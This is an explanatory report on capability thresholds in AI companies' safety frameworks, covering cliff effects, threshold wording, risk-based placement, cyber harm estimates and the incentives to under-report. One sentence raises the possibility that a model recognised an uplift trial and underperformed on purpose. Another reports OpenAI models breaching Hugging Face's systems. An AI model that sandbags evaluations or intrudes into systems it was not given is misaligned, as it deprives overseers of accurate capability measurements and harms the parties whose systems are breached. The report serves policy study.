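# Capability thresholds in AI safety frameworks: designing them and handling cliff effects

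## How capability thresholds work and where the cliff comes from

A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance by an AI developer, at which a model must have stronger security, deployment and monitoring safeguards. AI companies set these thresholds in their safety frameworks, which are public documents that commit them to testing new models for abilities that could lead to severe harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. Because a model either reaches the threshold or does not, there is a cliff effect, in which a small change in measured capability near the threshold can cause a large change in what the developer has to do.

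Take two models from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, that differ only slightly in their skill at attacking computer systems. The company's assessors conclude that the first falls just short of "cyber uplift level 1" and that the second just reaches it. (Uplift is how much a model improves a person's success at a task over what they could do without it.) Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches that level when it gives enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. For the first model, Google DeepMind treats the cyber risk as acceptable and may go on developing and deploying it. For the second, several things change:

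- Google DeepMind has to build safeguards against cyber misuse and test how well they hold. The options include monitoring, user verification and the patching of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals.
- It has to assess the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains with those safeguards in place, and supplement the assessment with a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable.
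- A governance body inside the company must accept the assessment before external deployment.
- The model's weights, the learned numbers that would let a thief run a copy, should have "Security Level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced attackers short of states. The company can settle for less if it judges its existing security adequate or thinks the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the risks.
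- If the company finds an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, it aims to share information with governments.

Google DeepMind has no intermediate level for cyber, so on paper the requirements drop all at once below the threshold. In practice, the first model would probably still face some extra measures, because the company also sets alert thresholds, which flag that a model may reach the capability threshold before the next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company examines it more closely and prepares a response plan, and most such plans include the same kinds of safeguards that the second model needs. The company may therefore apply some of those safeguards to the first model, but at its discretion.

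Real pairs of models are rarely this close. OpenAI rated its security model GPT-5.6 Cyber "High" and its successor, GPT-6 Cyber, "Critical", the top level of its framework. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, in November 2026 OpenAI opened the older model to every customer in its access tier for authorised security work, but at first limited the newer one to select customers in that tier. The newer model may well be much more capable, so the difference in access cannot all count as a cliff effect.

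### The parts of an if-then rule

A threshold is the "if" half of an if-then rule. If a model can do a certain thing, then certain safeguards must be in place. The rule starts from a threat model, which is a plausible way that something a model can do could lead to severe harm. METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compared twelve companies' frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found that the most common threat models were biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

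Companies do not agree on which threats deserve a threshold. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) prioritizes a risk if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and instantaneous or irremediable. The same revision moved persuasion out of the framework, while Google DeepMind has what it calls an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation. A model that is exceptionally good at manipulation could therefore cross a threshold at Google DeepMind but not at OpenAI.

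The developer derives the capability threshold from the threat model. Google DeepMind looks for the minimal set of capabilities a model must have for harm to be possible by the route the threat model describes. Read strictly, this makes the threshold a necessary condition for harm, not a sufficient one. A model above it might still never contribute to an attack, because nobody tries or because the safeguards work, but the developer can no longer rely on the model lacking a capability the attack needs.

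A threshold usually specifies a person, a task and a baseline. OpenAI's High level for biology and chemistry, as METR quotes it, covers a model that gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to someone with a basic technical background who wants to create a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI. In cybersecurity, a model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out new strategies of attack against hardened targets given only a high-level goal. Test results alone can't establish whether a model's assistance is "meaningful" or whether it can exploit flaws in "many" systems, so somebody has to judge. xAI and the start-up Magic rely on quantitative benchmarks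 instead, while Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds because they are more flexible.

Evaluations test whether a model has reached a threshold. Google DeepMind runs "early warning evaluations", in which it tries to give the model the tools and computing power that a determined user would. Without this effort to bring out a model's full ability, called elicitation, a test can wrongly place the model below a threshold. The company fully assesses each new frontier model before its first external deployment. It repeats the assessment for later versions only if they have gained enough ability to undermine the earlier argument that the risk was acceptable.

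For AI research, the evidence can come from the developer's own work. Google DeepMind reasons that outsiders are unlikely to put much more effort into AI research than it does, so its own rate of progress is a fair guide. One of its levels applies only once a model "has been used to accelerate AI development". Two copies of the same model could therefore be classified differently, depending on how their owners had used them.

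Anthropic has moved further away from judging a threshold by a single model. Its threshold for AI research concerns a doubling of the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article written with an AI co-author, quotes a filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic declared this threshold met based on "what we expect from future models". A day earlier, the company had written that it did not consider the threshold met by its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, though with some uncertainty. Zinner sees no contradiction, since one statement is about a model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. But anyone who drafts a threshold has to specify whether it can be crossed by a model or by the expected course of research.

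The "then" half sets out the required safeguards, and their timing matters as much as their content. At OpenAI, a model that reaches High needs sufficient safeguards before deployment and security controls during development. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards against the associated risks during development, even if the company never plans to release it. *Path to Astra* is OpenAI's account of its first Critical designation, in September 2026.

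A few words in a framework can determine how much a threshold crossing triggers. Fortune (2026) recounts a dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first OpenAI model to reach High in cyber. Safety experts claimed that OpenAI had failed to apply safeguards against misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. OpenAI replied that its framework required those safeguards only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods, which it said the model had not demonstrated. On that reading, crossing the High cyber threshold triggered only part of the response. Even when nobody disputes the trigger, the required standard can be vague. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the directions for misuse safeguards sensible but the level of assurance they must reach "very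 unclear".

If the safeguards are not ready, the last part of the rule requires the developer to hold back the model or, at the highest levels, stop developing it. This requirement gives the threshold its force, but it is also where companies leave themselves the most discretion. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promises to confirm first that the risk landscape has changed and to acknowledge the adjustment publicly. Google DeepMind can cite the weaker safeguards on a rival's equally capable model as a reason why its own release adds little risk. Anthropic (2026), in the version history of its Responsible Scaling Policy, affirms that it remains free to pause development even where the policy does not require it, but this does not commit the company to pausing.

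### Capability, risk and compute thresholds

A capability threshold concerns what a model can do, while a risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm, which also depend on who has access, what safeguards are in place and how the model tends to behave. A model can therefore cross a capability threshold while staying below a risk threshold. For example, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July 2026 posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

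Google DeepMind uses a capability threshold and then a risk threshold. Reaching a capability level starts the process, and a finding that residual risk has fallen to "an acceptable level" ends it. The company doesn't quantify "acceptable", so the risk threshold is far harder for an outsider to check than the capability threshold. A threshold's label doesn't always match what it measures. Meta uses the term "risk thresholds", but it defines its moderate and high ones by how much uplift a model gives towards a threat scenario, which is a measure of capability.

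A compute threshold is a set amount of training computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Lawmakers use it as a proxy for capability when deciding which models or developers a law covers. Developers can estimate a model's training compute before the model exists, but that figure doesn't directly show whether the finished model can help anyone build a weapon.

### The shape of the cliff

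With a single threshold *T*, a graph of required safeguard strength against capability is flat up to *T*, jumps by a height *D*, and is flat again. Two models at *T − e* and *T + e* differ in capability by only 2*e*, but the safeguards they require differ in strength by *D*, however small *e* is.

A framework can replace a single threshold with several smaller steps. If *n* equal steps share the same total rise in requirements, *D*, the requirements for two models on either side of one step differ by *D/n*. A ramp removes the jump altogether. Requirements rise steadily between capability levels *T* and *T + w*, with slope *D/w*, so the requirements for two models 2*e* apart differ by at most 2*eD/w*, which approaches zero as the models' capabilities converge. Suppose *D* is 100 units of safeguards and two models on either side of a step are one point apart on some capability scale. Their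 requirements differ by 100 units with a single step, 25 with four steps, and at most 5 with a ramp 20 points wide.

Minimum requirements don't change between thresholds, so a model that barely reaches High faces the same ones as a model that almost reaches Critical, though the second is presumably more dangerous. Requirements could instead rise gradually with capability, but only if the developer could measure capability that finely and add safeguards in equally small steps. Some safeguards are all-or-nothing, such as requiring a governance body to approve a release.

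The vertical axis isn't really a single quantity either, although parts of it can be measured. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* puts the overhead of OpenAI's new token-level monitoring, which follows a model's output piece by piece, at roughly 20% of compute. OpenAI made this monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs in August 2026. The figure doesn't cleanly measure a step, because OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the urgency of the company's stronger safeguards both to the prospect that its Astra model would reach Critical and to a separate incident in which OpenAI models breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

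### The frameworks in force

Google DeepMind made its safety requirements somewhat more gradual in April 2026 by adding "Tracked Capability Levels" below its Critical Capability Levels in some domains. A model that can help cause significant but not severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons now needs a residual risk assessment. One that can help cause severe harm also needs a safety case and is subject to the recommended security level. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomed the new levels but objected that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

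| Framework | Version and date | Levels | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.3, 26 May 2026 | Thresholds include AI research and novel chemical or biological weapons | Risk Reports quantify risk across all deployed models; Frontier Safety Roadmaps set safety goals |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | 2, 15 April 2025; rewrite announced August 2026 | High | Safeguards before deployment; security controls during development |
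| | | Critical | Safeguards during development as well |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | 3.1, 17 April 2026 | Tracked Capability Level | Residual risk assessment; adequate security |
| | | Critical Capability Level | Safety case in addition; recommended security from level 2+ to level 4 |

Anthropic's row differs from the others. Until version 2.2, certain thresholds required a fixed package, the "ASL-3" security or deployment standard. Version 3.0, a comprehensive rewrite from February 2026, introduced the Risk Reports and Roadmaps, which cover the company's models and plans as a whole. OpenAI's row may change soon. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that a new version was in progress.

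### Origins and spread

METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and Anthropic released its first in September of that year. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish protocols for evaluating and mitigating severe risks. Four more have joined since. By December 2025, METR had found twelve published frameworks.

Nine of the twelve policies contained capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. Only six companies appear in all three of METR's lists: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Magic and xAI had thresholds but no commitment to full elicitation, which weakens the "if" half of the rule. Naver had conditions for halting deployment but no capability threshold to trigger them. These counts don't measure how strict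 the clauses are, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both since replaced the versions that METR examined.

Each company still sets its own thresholds. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed common thresholds for the whole industry, under which developers would show that their safeguards suffice before building more powerful systems. The first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). One proposed measure is perplexity, which tracks how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. Because perplexity indicates general ability and isn't tied to a particular weapon or attack, using it would depart from thresholds that start from a threat model. In September OpenAI had paused training and testing of its strongest models while it worked on safety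 and security, and it cited the resulting competitive disadvantage as a reason for wanting rivals to face the same threshold.

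## Choosing what the threshold measures and where to put it

A threshold can measure what a model can do, how much it adds to what people can do (uplift), or the expected harm from releasing it. A cyber threshold, for example, could measure whether the model can break into a corporate network on its own, how much more often criminals succeed when they use it, or how many extra dollars of damage its release would cause each year. Each of these measures is closer than the last to what people care about, but harder to estimate and check.

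### Capability, uplift and expected harm

Capability is the easiest of these to measure and audit. An outside tester with access to the model and the same test can repeat the developer's result. But Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call a model's capabilities an imperfect proxy for risk, because harm also depends on how many malicious people there are, how able and willing they are to use the model, and how well society has prepared. A developer that considers only whether a capability could cause a catastrophe, and not how likely that is, may set the threshold too low and restrict models that pose little danger.

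Uplift is closer to harm because it counts only what the model adds. Testers measure it by giving people the same task with and without the model and comparing the results. Such trials tend to be small and hard to repeat. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) collects the results of Anthropic's trials on biological tasks. Scores were 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just short of the threshold of 2 that Anthropic had preregistered. Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so the rise and the later dip may both be noise. The dip could also mean that Opus 4.6 recognised the trial and underperformed.

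Whether a model crosses a threshold also depends on the baseline it is compared with. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, warn against comparing a new model only with models already on the market. If each release is only slightly more dangerous than the last, risk can grow without any release crossing the threshold. Ten successive releases that each raise the danger by 10% would multiply it by about 2.6.

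Expected harm gives different threats a common unit, so a company is less likely to accept far more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons without noticing. But the estimates are unreliable because there are few past incidents to learn from, and the evidence is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence on attackers. An auditor can inspect the assumptions but often has no outcomes to check them against. Koessler and colleagues add that a company can exploit this uncertainty to produce a conveniently low figure. One remedy they suggest is to have different assessors estimate each stage of an attack, which makes it harder for any one of them to manipulate the total.

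### From a risk limit to a capability threshold

Because risk is the better principle and capability the better measurement, Koessler and colleagues propose using a risk threshold to help set the capability threshold. The procedure has three steps:

1. State how much risk is acceptable. For example, the likelihood that cybercriminals use the system to cause a given amount of damage may rise by no more than a given number of percentage points.
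2. Build a risk model, which maps the pathways from a capability to the harm. Nobody can list every pathway for a general-purpose technology, so the developer starts with a few key scenarios.
3. Find the capability level at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit, and the safeguards that would bring it back down. That level becomes the capability threshold, and those safeguards become the required ones.

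Suppose a regulator will accept ten additional expected deaths a year from one kind of attack, and the risk model assumes two attempts a year and 5,000 deaths from each success. Each percentage point that an AI model adds to the chance of success then means 100 more expected deaths a year (2 × 0.01 × 5,000), so the AI model may add at most a tenth of a point. The developer would set the capability threshold at the test result that corresponds to that increase. If there were actually twenty attempts a year, the permitted increase would shrink to a hundredth of a point. The hardest part is probably translating a test score into a chance of success, for which there is no formula.

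The scope of a limit matters as much as its level. The US aerospace industry used to have separate limits for explosive debris, toxic release and blast during a rocket launch, each set at 30 in a million. It later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million, about the sum of the three. If a company writes a separate threshold for each threat and gives cyber, biological and chemical risk the full allowance each, it triples the total risk it allows.

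Other industries offer precedents for where to put a threshold, but these differ widely. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the annual probability that regulators accept ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Some regulators use two limits instead of one. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between these limits, operators must reduce the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth, a principle common to many industries. Because the limits differ by a factor of 100, a small change in estimated risk doesn't by itself change a risk from acceptable to unacceptable.

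Koessler and colleagues want risk estimates to inform capability thresholds but not determine them, at least until the estimates improve. A company could find that one of its thresholds allows too much risk and still keep it, because the capability has large benefits or because the company has good reason to distrust the estimate. This is sensible given how weak the estimates are, but it also allows the motivated reasoning that a limit set in advance is meant to prevent, unless the company has to publish the estimate and its reasons for overriding it.

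### Estimating harm from a cyber-capable model

Anterola and colleagues tried this kind of estimate for cyberattacks, as part of a search for minimum thresholds that all developers could share. For each pathway, such as phishing or ransomware, expected harm is the number of attacks per year (*N*) times the chance that an attack succeeds (*P*) times the harm per success (*h*). They subtract the harm without AI from the harm with it, scale the difference by a factor *s* for the form of release, and add up the pathways:

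Δ*H* = Σ *s* × (*N*₁*P*₁*h*₁ − *N*₀*P*₀*h*₀)

Here 1 marks the values with AI and 0 marks the values without it. The factor *s* is 1 when the public can use the model through the developer's servers and 2 when anyone can download the weights. It is a small fraction when only vetted customers have access.

The reference model is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. For ransomware attacks on large companies, the calculation goes as follows:

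- Without AI, criminals make 50,000 attempts a year. Half succeed, at $4 million each, for a total of $100 billion.
- The model adds 10% more attempts, or 5,000.
- Of these, 60% succeed, because Mythos Preview completed six of ten runs through a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. That makes 3,000 more successes.
- Total harm rises to $112 billion. Subtracting the $100 billion baseline leaves $12 billion.
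- With open weights the figure doubles to $24 billion. With access for vetted customers only, the factor for this pathway is 0.009 and the figure drops to $108 million.

Across ten pathways, public access to the model adds a total of $67.9 billion of harm a year. To bring that below $1 billion, a figure Anterola and colleagues take from California and New York law, the developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of the public level. The calculation therefore shows how strong the safeguards need to be, as well as why they are needed.

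The authors present the parameters as illustrative priors and warn against using them for release decisions without independent validation. The baseline of $500 billion a year for all cybercrime could plausibly be from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and the authors chose the values for the ten pathways to add up to that baseline. They cite no source for the release factors. The 60% success rate comes from a simulation, but the authors get only 8.4% when they multiply another team's estimates for the phases of such an attack. Using that rate would cut the $12 billion to about $1.7 billion.

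Other assumptions lower the estimate. The calculation counts only the additional attempts, which assumes that existing attackers gain nothing from the model. If the success rate of all 55,000 attempts rose to 60%, the same pathway would add $32 billion. The estimate for a single pathway can therefore range from under $2 billion to over $30 billion, depending on which reasonable assumptions an analyst chooses.

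Anterola and colleagues claim confidence in only one result, that public access adds more than $1 billion of harm a year. This holds across the whole range for the baseline, and even if AI helps defenders enough to cancel all the harm from phishing, fraud and other low-skill attacks, which would leave about $18 billion. But the legal figure applies to a single incident, while theirs is an annual total made up mostly of small crimes, so a total above the legal figure doesn't show that the model would cause a catastrophe in the legal sense.

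### How the wording changes the verdict

OpenAI and Google DeepMind word their cyber thresholds differently, so a model could reach one and not the other. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets. It reaches Google DeepMind's level only if it provides enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale".

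Suppose a model can automate intrusions into reasonably hardened networks, but few criminals need it because most who want this ability can already hire someone who has it. If the model leads to 20 more successful attacks a year at $4 million each, the added harm is $80 million a year. The model has the capability that OpenAI describes, but $80 million is hard to call severe. Anterola and colleagues argue from the wording alone that a model could meet one definition and not the other, and they don't identify a real model that does.

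Under the harm-based wording, whether a model crosses the threshold depends on what "severe" means. Stelling, Murray and colleagues found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) that Google DeepMind doesn't define the term. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Even the $67.9 billion estimated for Mythos Preview would fall short of that standard, though it would far exceed the $1 billion one.

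The opposite mismatch is also possible. In the same calculation, a model that never completes the simulated network attack still adds nearly $50 billion of harm, almost all of it through phishing, fraud and other low-skill attacks. Such a model might reach a harm-based threshold first, provided that mass phishing counts as "high impact".

OpenAI's threshold also depends on more than capability. Anterola and colleagues classify it as a capability threshold with no stated point of comparison, but the word "existing" implies one, because a bottleneck exists only relative to what attackers can already do. Once attackers have tools that automate these attacks, a later model with the same skill arguably removes no bottleneck. A drafter who wants a threshold based on capability alone should leave such words out.

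Anthropic's policy set no threshold for cyber operations, so any cyber safeguards were up to the company. Version 2.2 named cyber operations as a possible serious risk but left the threshold undecided, and version 3.0 dropped the category. GPT-5.5 completed two of ten runs through the simulated attack, and in April 2026 OpenAI treated it as High and added safeguards. Mythos Preview completed six of ten in the most recent evaluation, but no cyber threshold in Anthropic's policy applied to it.

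### Biological weapons and AI research

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found no threshold they could defend with numbers. The formula is the same, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there is no observed data on the rate of attempts, the chance of completing one or the death toll. Experts can estimate what a hypothetical attacker would achieve, but no later record of attacks will show whether they were right.

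There is no adequate test either. An adequate test must cover the whole path from planning to delivery, leave room for better models to score higher, and be trusted by evaluators beyond a single company. The simulated network attack comes close to meeting these requirements for cyber, but no biological test does. Models have reached the ceiling on questions about planning. They score about 52% on practical virology problems, compared with 22% for experts, but those problems cover only part of the path. Anthropic's uplift trials come closest to covering all of it, but outsiders can't replicate them.

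High scores on the early stages of an attack are weak evidence about the overall chance of success, because an attacker has to complete every stage. Suppose a novice has a 50% chance of planning correctly and a 0.1% chance of completing the remaining stages. A model that guarantees correct planning doubles the overall chance of success, but only from 0.05% to 0.1%. That increase would cross a threshold set at "twice the baseline". To avoid this problem, Koessler and colleagues recommend stating increases in absolute terms. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks, for example, is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

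Anterola and colleagues keep a ratio, with 2 as an example, in their outline of a future biological threshold. But they would count it only if the uplift is concentrated in the physical and practical stages, such as obtaining materials, where most attempts would now fail. They also caution that laboratory automation and biological design tools are making these stages easier, so the chance of success there may not stay low.

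Better wording wouldn't solve this. The developers' lower biological thresholds are already similar, since they all concern help for people with limited expertise or resources. Anthropic wrote in its report on Claude Opus 4.7 that many models already give "significant help" towards novel weapons if its upper threshold is taken literally, but that this reading doesn't match the risk it cares about. Because Anthropic doesn't apply the threshold as written, the text gives an auditor little basis for judging whether a model has crossed it.

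Automated AI research has no specific pathway to harm to model, so Anterola and colleagues measure the speed of progress. They propose a threshold of five times the trend for at least three months, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Mythos Preview scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the index, 16 points more than a model released 134 days earlier. That is a pace of about 43.6 points a year, or 2.7 times the trend of 16.4, which is below the proposed threshold.

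Anthropic's own threshold is a doubling of the pace, sustained for a year. This produces the same extra progress as five times the trend for three months, since both put AI one year ahead of schedule. An outsider can check a rate like this from published scores but can't tell from them what caused it, and a larger computing budget could produce the same acceleration. The measure also lags, because a model's score reflects research done before that model could help. Version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy partly avoids the lag by also counting a doubling that the company expects but has not yet observed, although an outsider can't check that expectation against published scores.

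### Putting the line where danger rises sharply

A cliff effect is easier to defend if danger also rises sharply at the threshold, because models on either side then differ in the harm they could do as well as in the safeguards they need. If danger rises smoothly, a developer whose model is just above the threshold can fairly object that a rival's model just below it poses almost the same risk.

Anterola and colleagues propose that a model should trigger stronger cyber safeguards as soon as it can complete the simulated network attack at all. No model had done so before 2026. Their harm estimates allow a check on whether danger rises sharply there:

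| Model | Complete runs | Added harm per year, all pathways | From skilled intrusions into companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One that never finishes | 0 of 10 | $49.9 billion | none |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | $55.9 billion | $6 billion |
| Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 | $67.9 billion | $18 billion |

Estimated total harm is only 12% higher for GPT-5.5 than for the model that never finishes. That model's total is already about fifty times the $1 billion figure, so if that figure alone set the threshold for public release, the threshold would be much lower. But the estimates assume that all three models help equally with phishing and fraud, which hides any difference between them there. For skilled intrusions alone, estimated harm rises from zero to $6 billion. A threshold at this capability level is much easier to defend if it targets skilled intrusions than if it targets cyber harm in general.

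Anterola and colleagues justify the line by the change from no completed attacks to some, not by the dollar figures. The completion rate should rise steeply around that point because an attack with many steps fails if any step fails. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model that got each one right 90% of the time would complete the attack in 3% of runs. At 95% per step it would complete 19%, and at 98% it would complete 52%. The rise is steep but continuous, and real attackers may have ways around a step that defeats the model.

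To keep a single lucky run from triggering the safeguards, Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero. The requirement doesn't prevent this, because they use the Clopper–Pearson method, which puts the lower end above zero whenever there is at least one success. A model with a long-run success rate of 5% would cross the threshold in 40% of ten-run tests and 92% of fifty-run tests.

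Requiring the lower end to exceed 5% would prevent this. Two successes in ten runs give a lower end of about 3% and would fall short, while six give about 26% and would pass. The authors rejected such a cut-off because any particular number could be disputed, but they recommend fixing the number of runs, the test software and the model's text budget in advance, since a model that fails on a small budget may succeed on a larger one.

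There are also reasons to put the line below the steepest point. Raman and colleagues recommend acting at a "substantial" increase in risk, before it becomes "severe", because risk estimates are uncertain and many safeguards are easy to defeat. For models with open weights, which nobody can recall after release, they suggest a line about halfway to human expert ability. If danger climbs steeply only near expert level, models on either side of that line differ less, and an abrupt change in requirements is harder to justify. The designer gains safety but has to defend the line as a margin for error, since it doesn't mark a sharp change in danger.

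Where to put a threshold also depends on how well society can defend itself. Raman and colleagues would draw a firm line earlier for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons than for cyberattacks, because physical defences take longer and cost more than software patches. They also warn against setting the line so low that any detectable uplift crosses it, because that would give developers a reason to avoid sensitive tests. Under their proposal, a model crosses the CBRN threshold when it is "substantially more useful" than existing sources, but they define "substantial" only as more than detectable and give no number, which leaves a wide range of possible thresholds.

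### Thresholds without a stated risk tolerance

Most of these arguments about placement cannot be settled until someone states how much risk is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the risk-management organisation SaferAI, scored the frameworks of twelve companies from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria. None of the companies had fully stated its risk tolerance, and none had expressed it as a severity combined with a probability. xAI came close on severity, with a line at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain attacks, and OpenAI defines severe harm, but neither company says what probability of such an outcome it would accept.

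Without that number, the procedure that Koessler and colleagues propose cannot start. An outsider can check whether a company kept to its threshold, but not whether the threshold was in the right place. Stelling and colleagues scored companies on the evidence that their pairs of thresholds and safeguards keep the remaining risk below a stated tolerance. Google DeepMind, which gives reasons connecting its security levels to particular threats, scored highest at 50%. Half of the companies scored 10% or less.

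A stated tolerance would also make it easier to notice when a company changes its thresholds. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and its model Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for cyber. The final framework, published a month later, left them out. xAI may have had good reasons for the change, but if it had stated a tolerance, it would have had to explain either why the old thresholds were stricter than the tolerance required or why it now accepted more risk.

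The scores assess only companies' written frameworks, not their conduct, and Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which has since been replaced. The criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have decades of accident data, so some low marks may reflect how little anyone can quantify about AI. SaferAI also helped write one of the frameworks it graded, that of the Emirati company G42. The basic finding that the numbers are missing still holds, since any reader can confirm it in the frameworks.

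It is also unclear who should choose the numbers. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice, because the decision requires value judgements, such as how to weigh deaths against benefits. Raman and colleagues cite a survey in which 51 to 78% of experts wanted third parties to set the thresholds. Almost none of the twelve companies describe seeking outside advice on how much risk to accept. Designers also can't rely on copying the best existing practice. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would still score only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk, the lowest such ceiling in the four areas they graded.

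## Estimating the size of the step and what it does to incentives

The greater the burden of crossing a threshold, the more a developer gains by staying below it, or by seeming to. Economists call a rule a notch if the total burden jumps at a line, and a kink if only the rate at which it grows changes. An income tax has a kink if it charges a higher rate only on earnings above a set amount, and a notch if passing that amount applies the higher rate to the whole income.

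### The dominated range

Suppose each point of capability is worth *b* dollars a year to a developer, and the safeguards required at or above threshold *T* cost *F* dollars a year. A model just below the threshold earns about *bT* a year, and a model *x* points above it earns *b*(*T* + *x*) − *F* after the cost of safeguards. The developer gains from the more capable model only if *x* exceeds *F*/*b*. The range between *T* and *T* + *F*/*b* is called the dominated range, because a developer with a model there would do better with a weaker one just below the threshold.

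Suppose *b* is $10 million and *F* is $60 million (both figures are invented). The dominated range is 6 points wide. A model 2 points above the threshold earns $20 million a year more than one just below it but costs $60 million more, so the developer is $40 million a year worse off. If capability rises by 15 points a year, close to the trend of 16.4 that Anterola and colleagues used, the developer crosses the range in about five months.

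Both numbers are hard to estimate. *F* includes the computing power for monitoring, the engineers' time, the revenue lost while a release waits, and the customers who leave because a filter blocks their harmless requests. Some of this is a one-off expense, since a filter built for one model can protect the next. The value of a point, *b*, depends partly on rivals. In a close race, a small lead may win many customers, which raises *b* and narrows the dominated range.

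A developer can narrow the range by preparing early. If research on cheaper filters halves *F* to $30 million, the range shrinks to 3 points. A notch can therefore encourage useful safety work, but only when the developer knows what the safeguards are and has some chance of building them.

The dominated range is much wider when the safeguards don't exist and crossing the threshold means a pause. A developer that stops for *P* years while capability elsewhere rises by *g* points a year ends up *gP* points behind and loses *bgP* a year until it catches up. Dividing by *b* gives a dominated range of *gP* points. A two-year pause at 15 points a year produces a range of 30 points, which would take two years of normal progress to get through.

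### Why under-reporting is more tempting than holding back

Unlike a taxpayer, who can stay just below a bracket for years, an AI developer that tried to stay just below a threshold would fall further behind every month. Suppose the developer in the example continues its research but releases nothing above the threshold until the extra capability is worth the cost. Over the five months, it saves $24 million on safeguards but gives up $12 million in value from the stronger models it could have released, for a net gain of $12 million. If it also stops the research, it ends the five months 6 points behind, which costs $60 million a year for as long as the gap lasts.

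If the developer instead releases the stronger models and reports them as below the threshold, it saves the full $24 million and gives up nothing. The saving continues at $60 million a year until somebody corrects the report. A fast-moving developer therefore has more reason to under-measure or under-report capability than to limit it.

A developer doesn't have to lie to get a score below the threshold for a model that is above it. Suppose a model is really 2 points above the threshold, and the developer can choose among five defensible tests, each with a standard error of 3 points. Any one test puts the model below the threshold about a quarter of the time. If the errors are independent, at least one of the five does so about 77% of the time. A team that sincerely prefers the most reassuring test will therefore usually get a score below the threshold.

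Fear of exposure weakens the incentive to under-report. If there is a 10% chance that outsiders discover the under-reporting, the penalty has to be more than $240 million to outweigh a saving of $24 million. Unlike a taxpayer, a developer that writes its own framework can also raise the threshold or make the required safeguards easier to meet, and there may be good technical reasons for either.

The calculation assumes a developer that cares only about money. Many people at AI companies care about safety for its own sake, and a company that makes a false report could lose staff as well as customers. But the incentive still affects close decisions, where honest people can disagree.

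### Evidence from taxes, cars and payrolls

Kleven and Waseem (2013), in *Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities*, studied an income tax in Pakistan that applied each bracket's rate to a person's whole income. For the self-employed, the rate rose from 5% to 7.5% at 300,000 rupees. Someone just below that line kept 285,000 rupees after tax, and someone above it had to earn about 308,100 to keep as much. In theory, nobody should report an income between 300,000 and 308,100 rupees.

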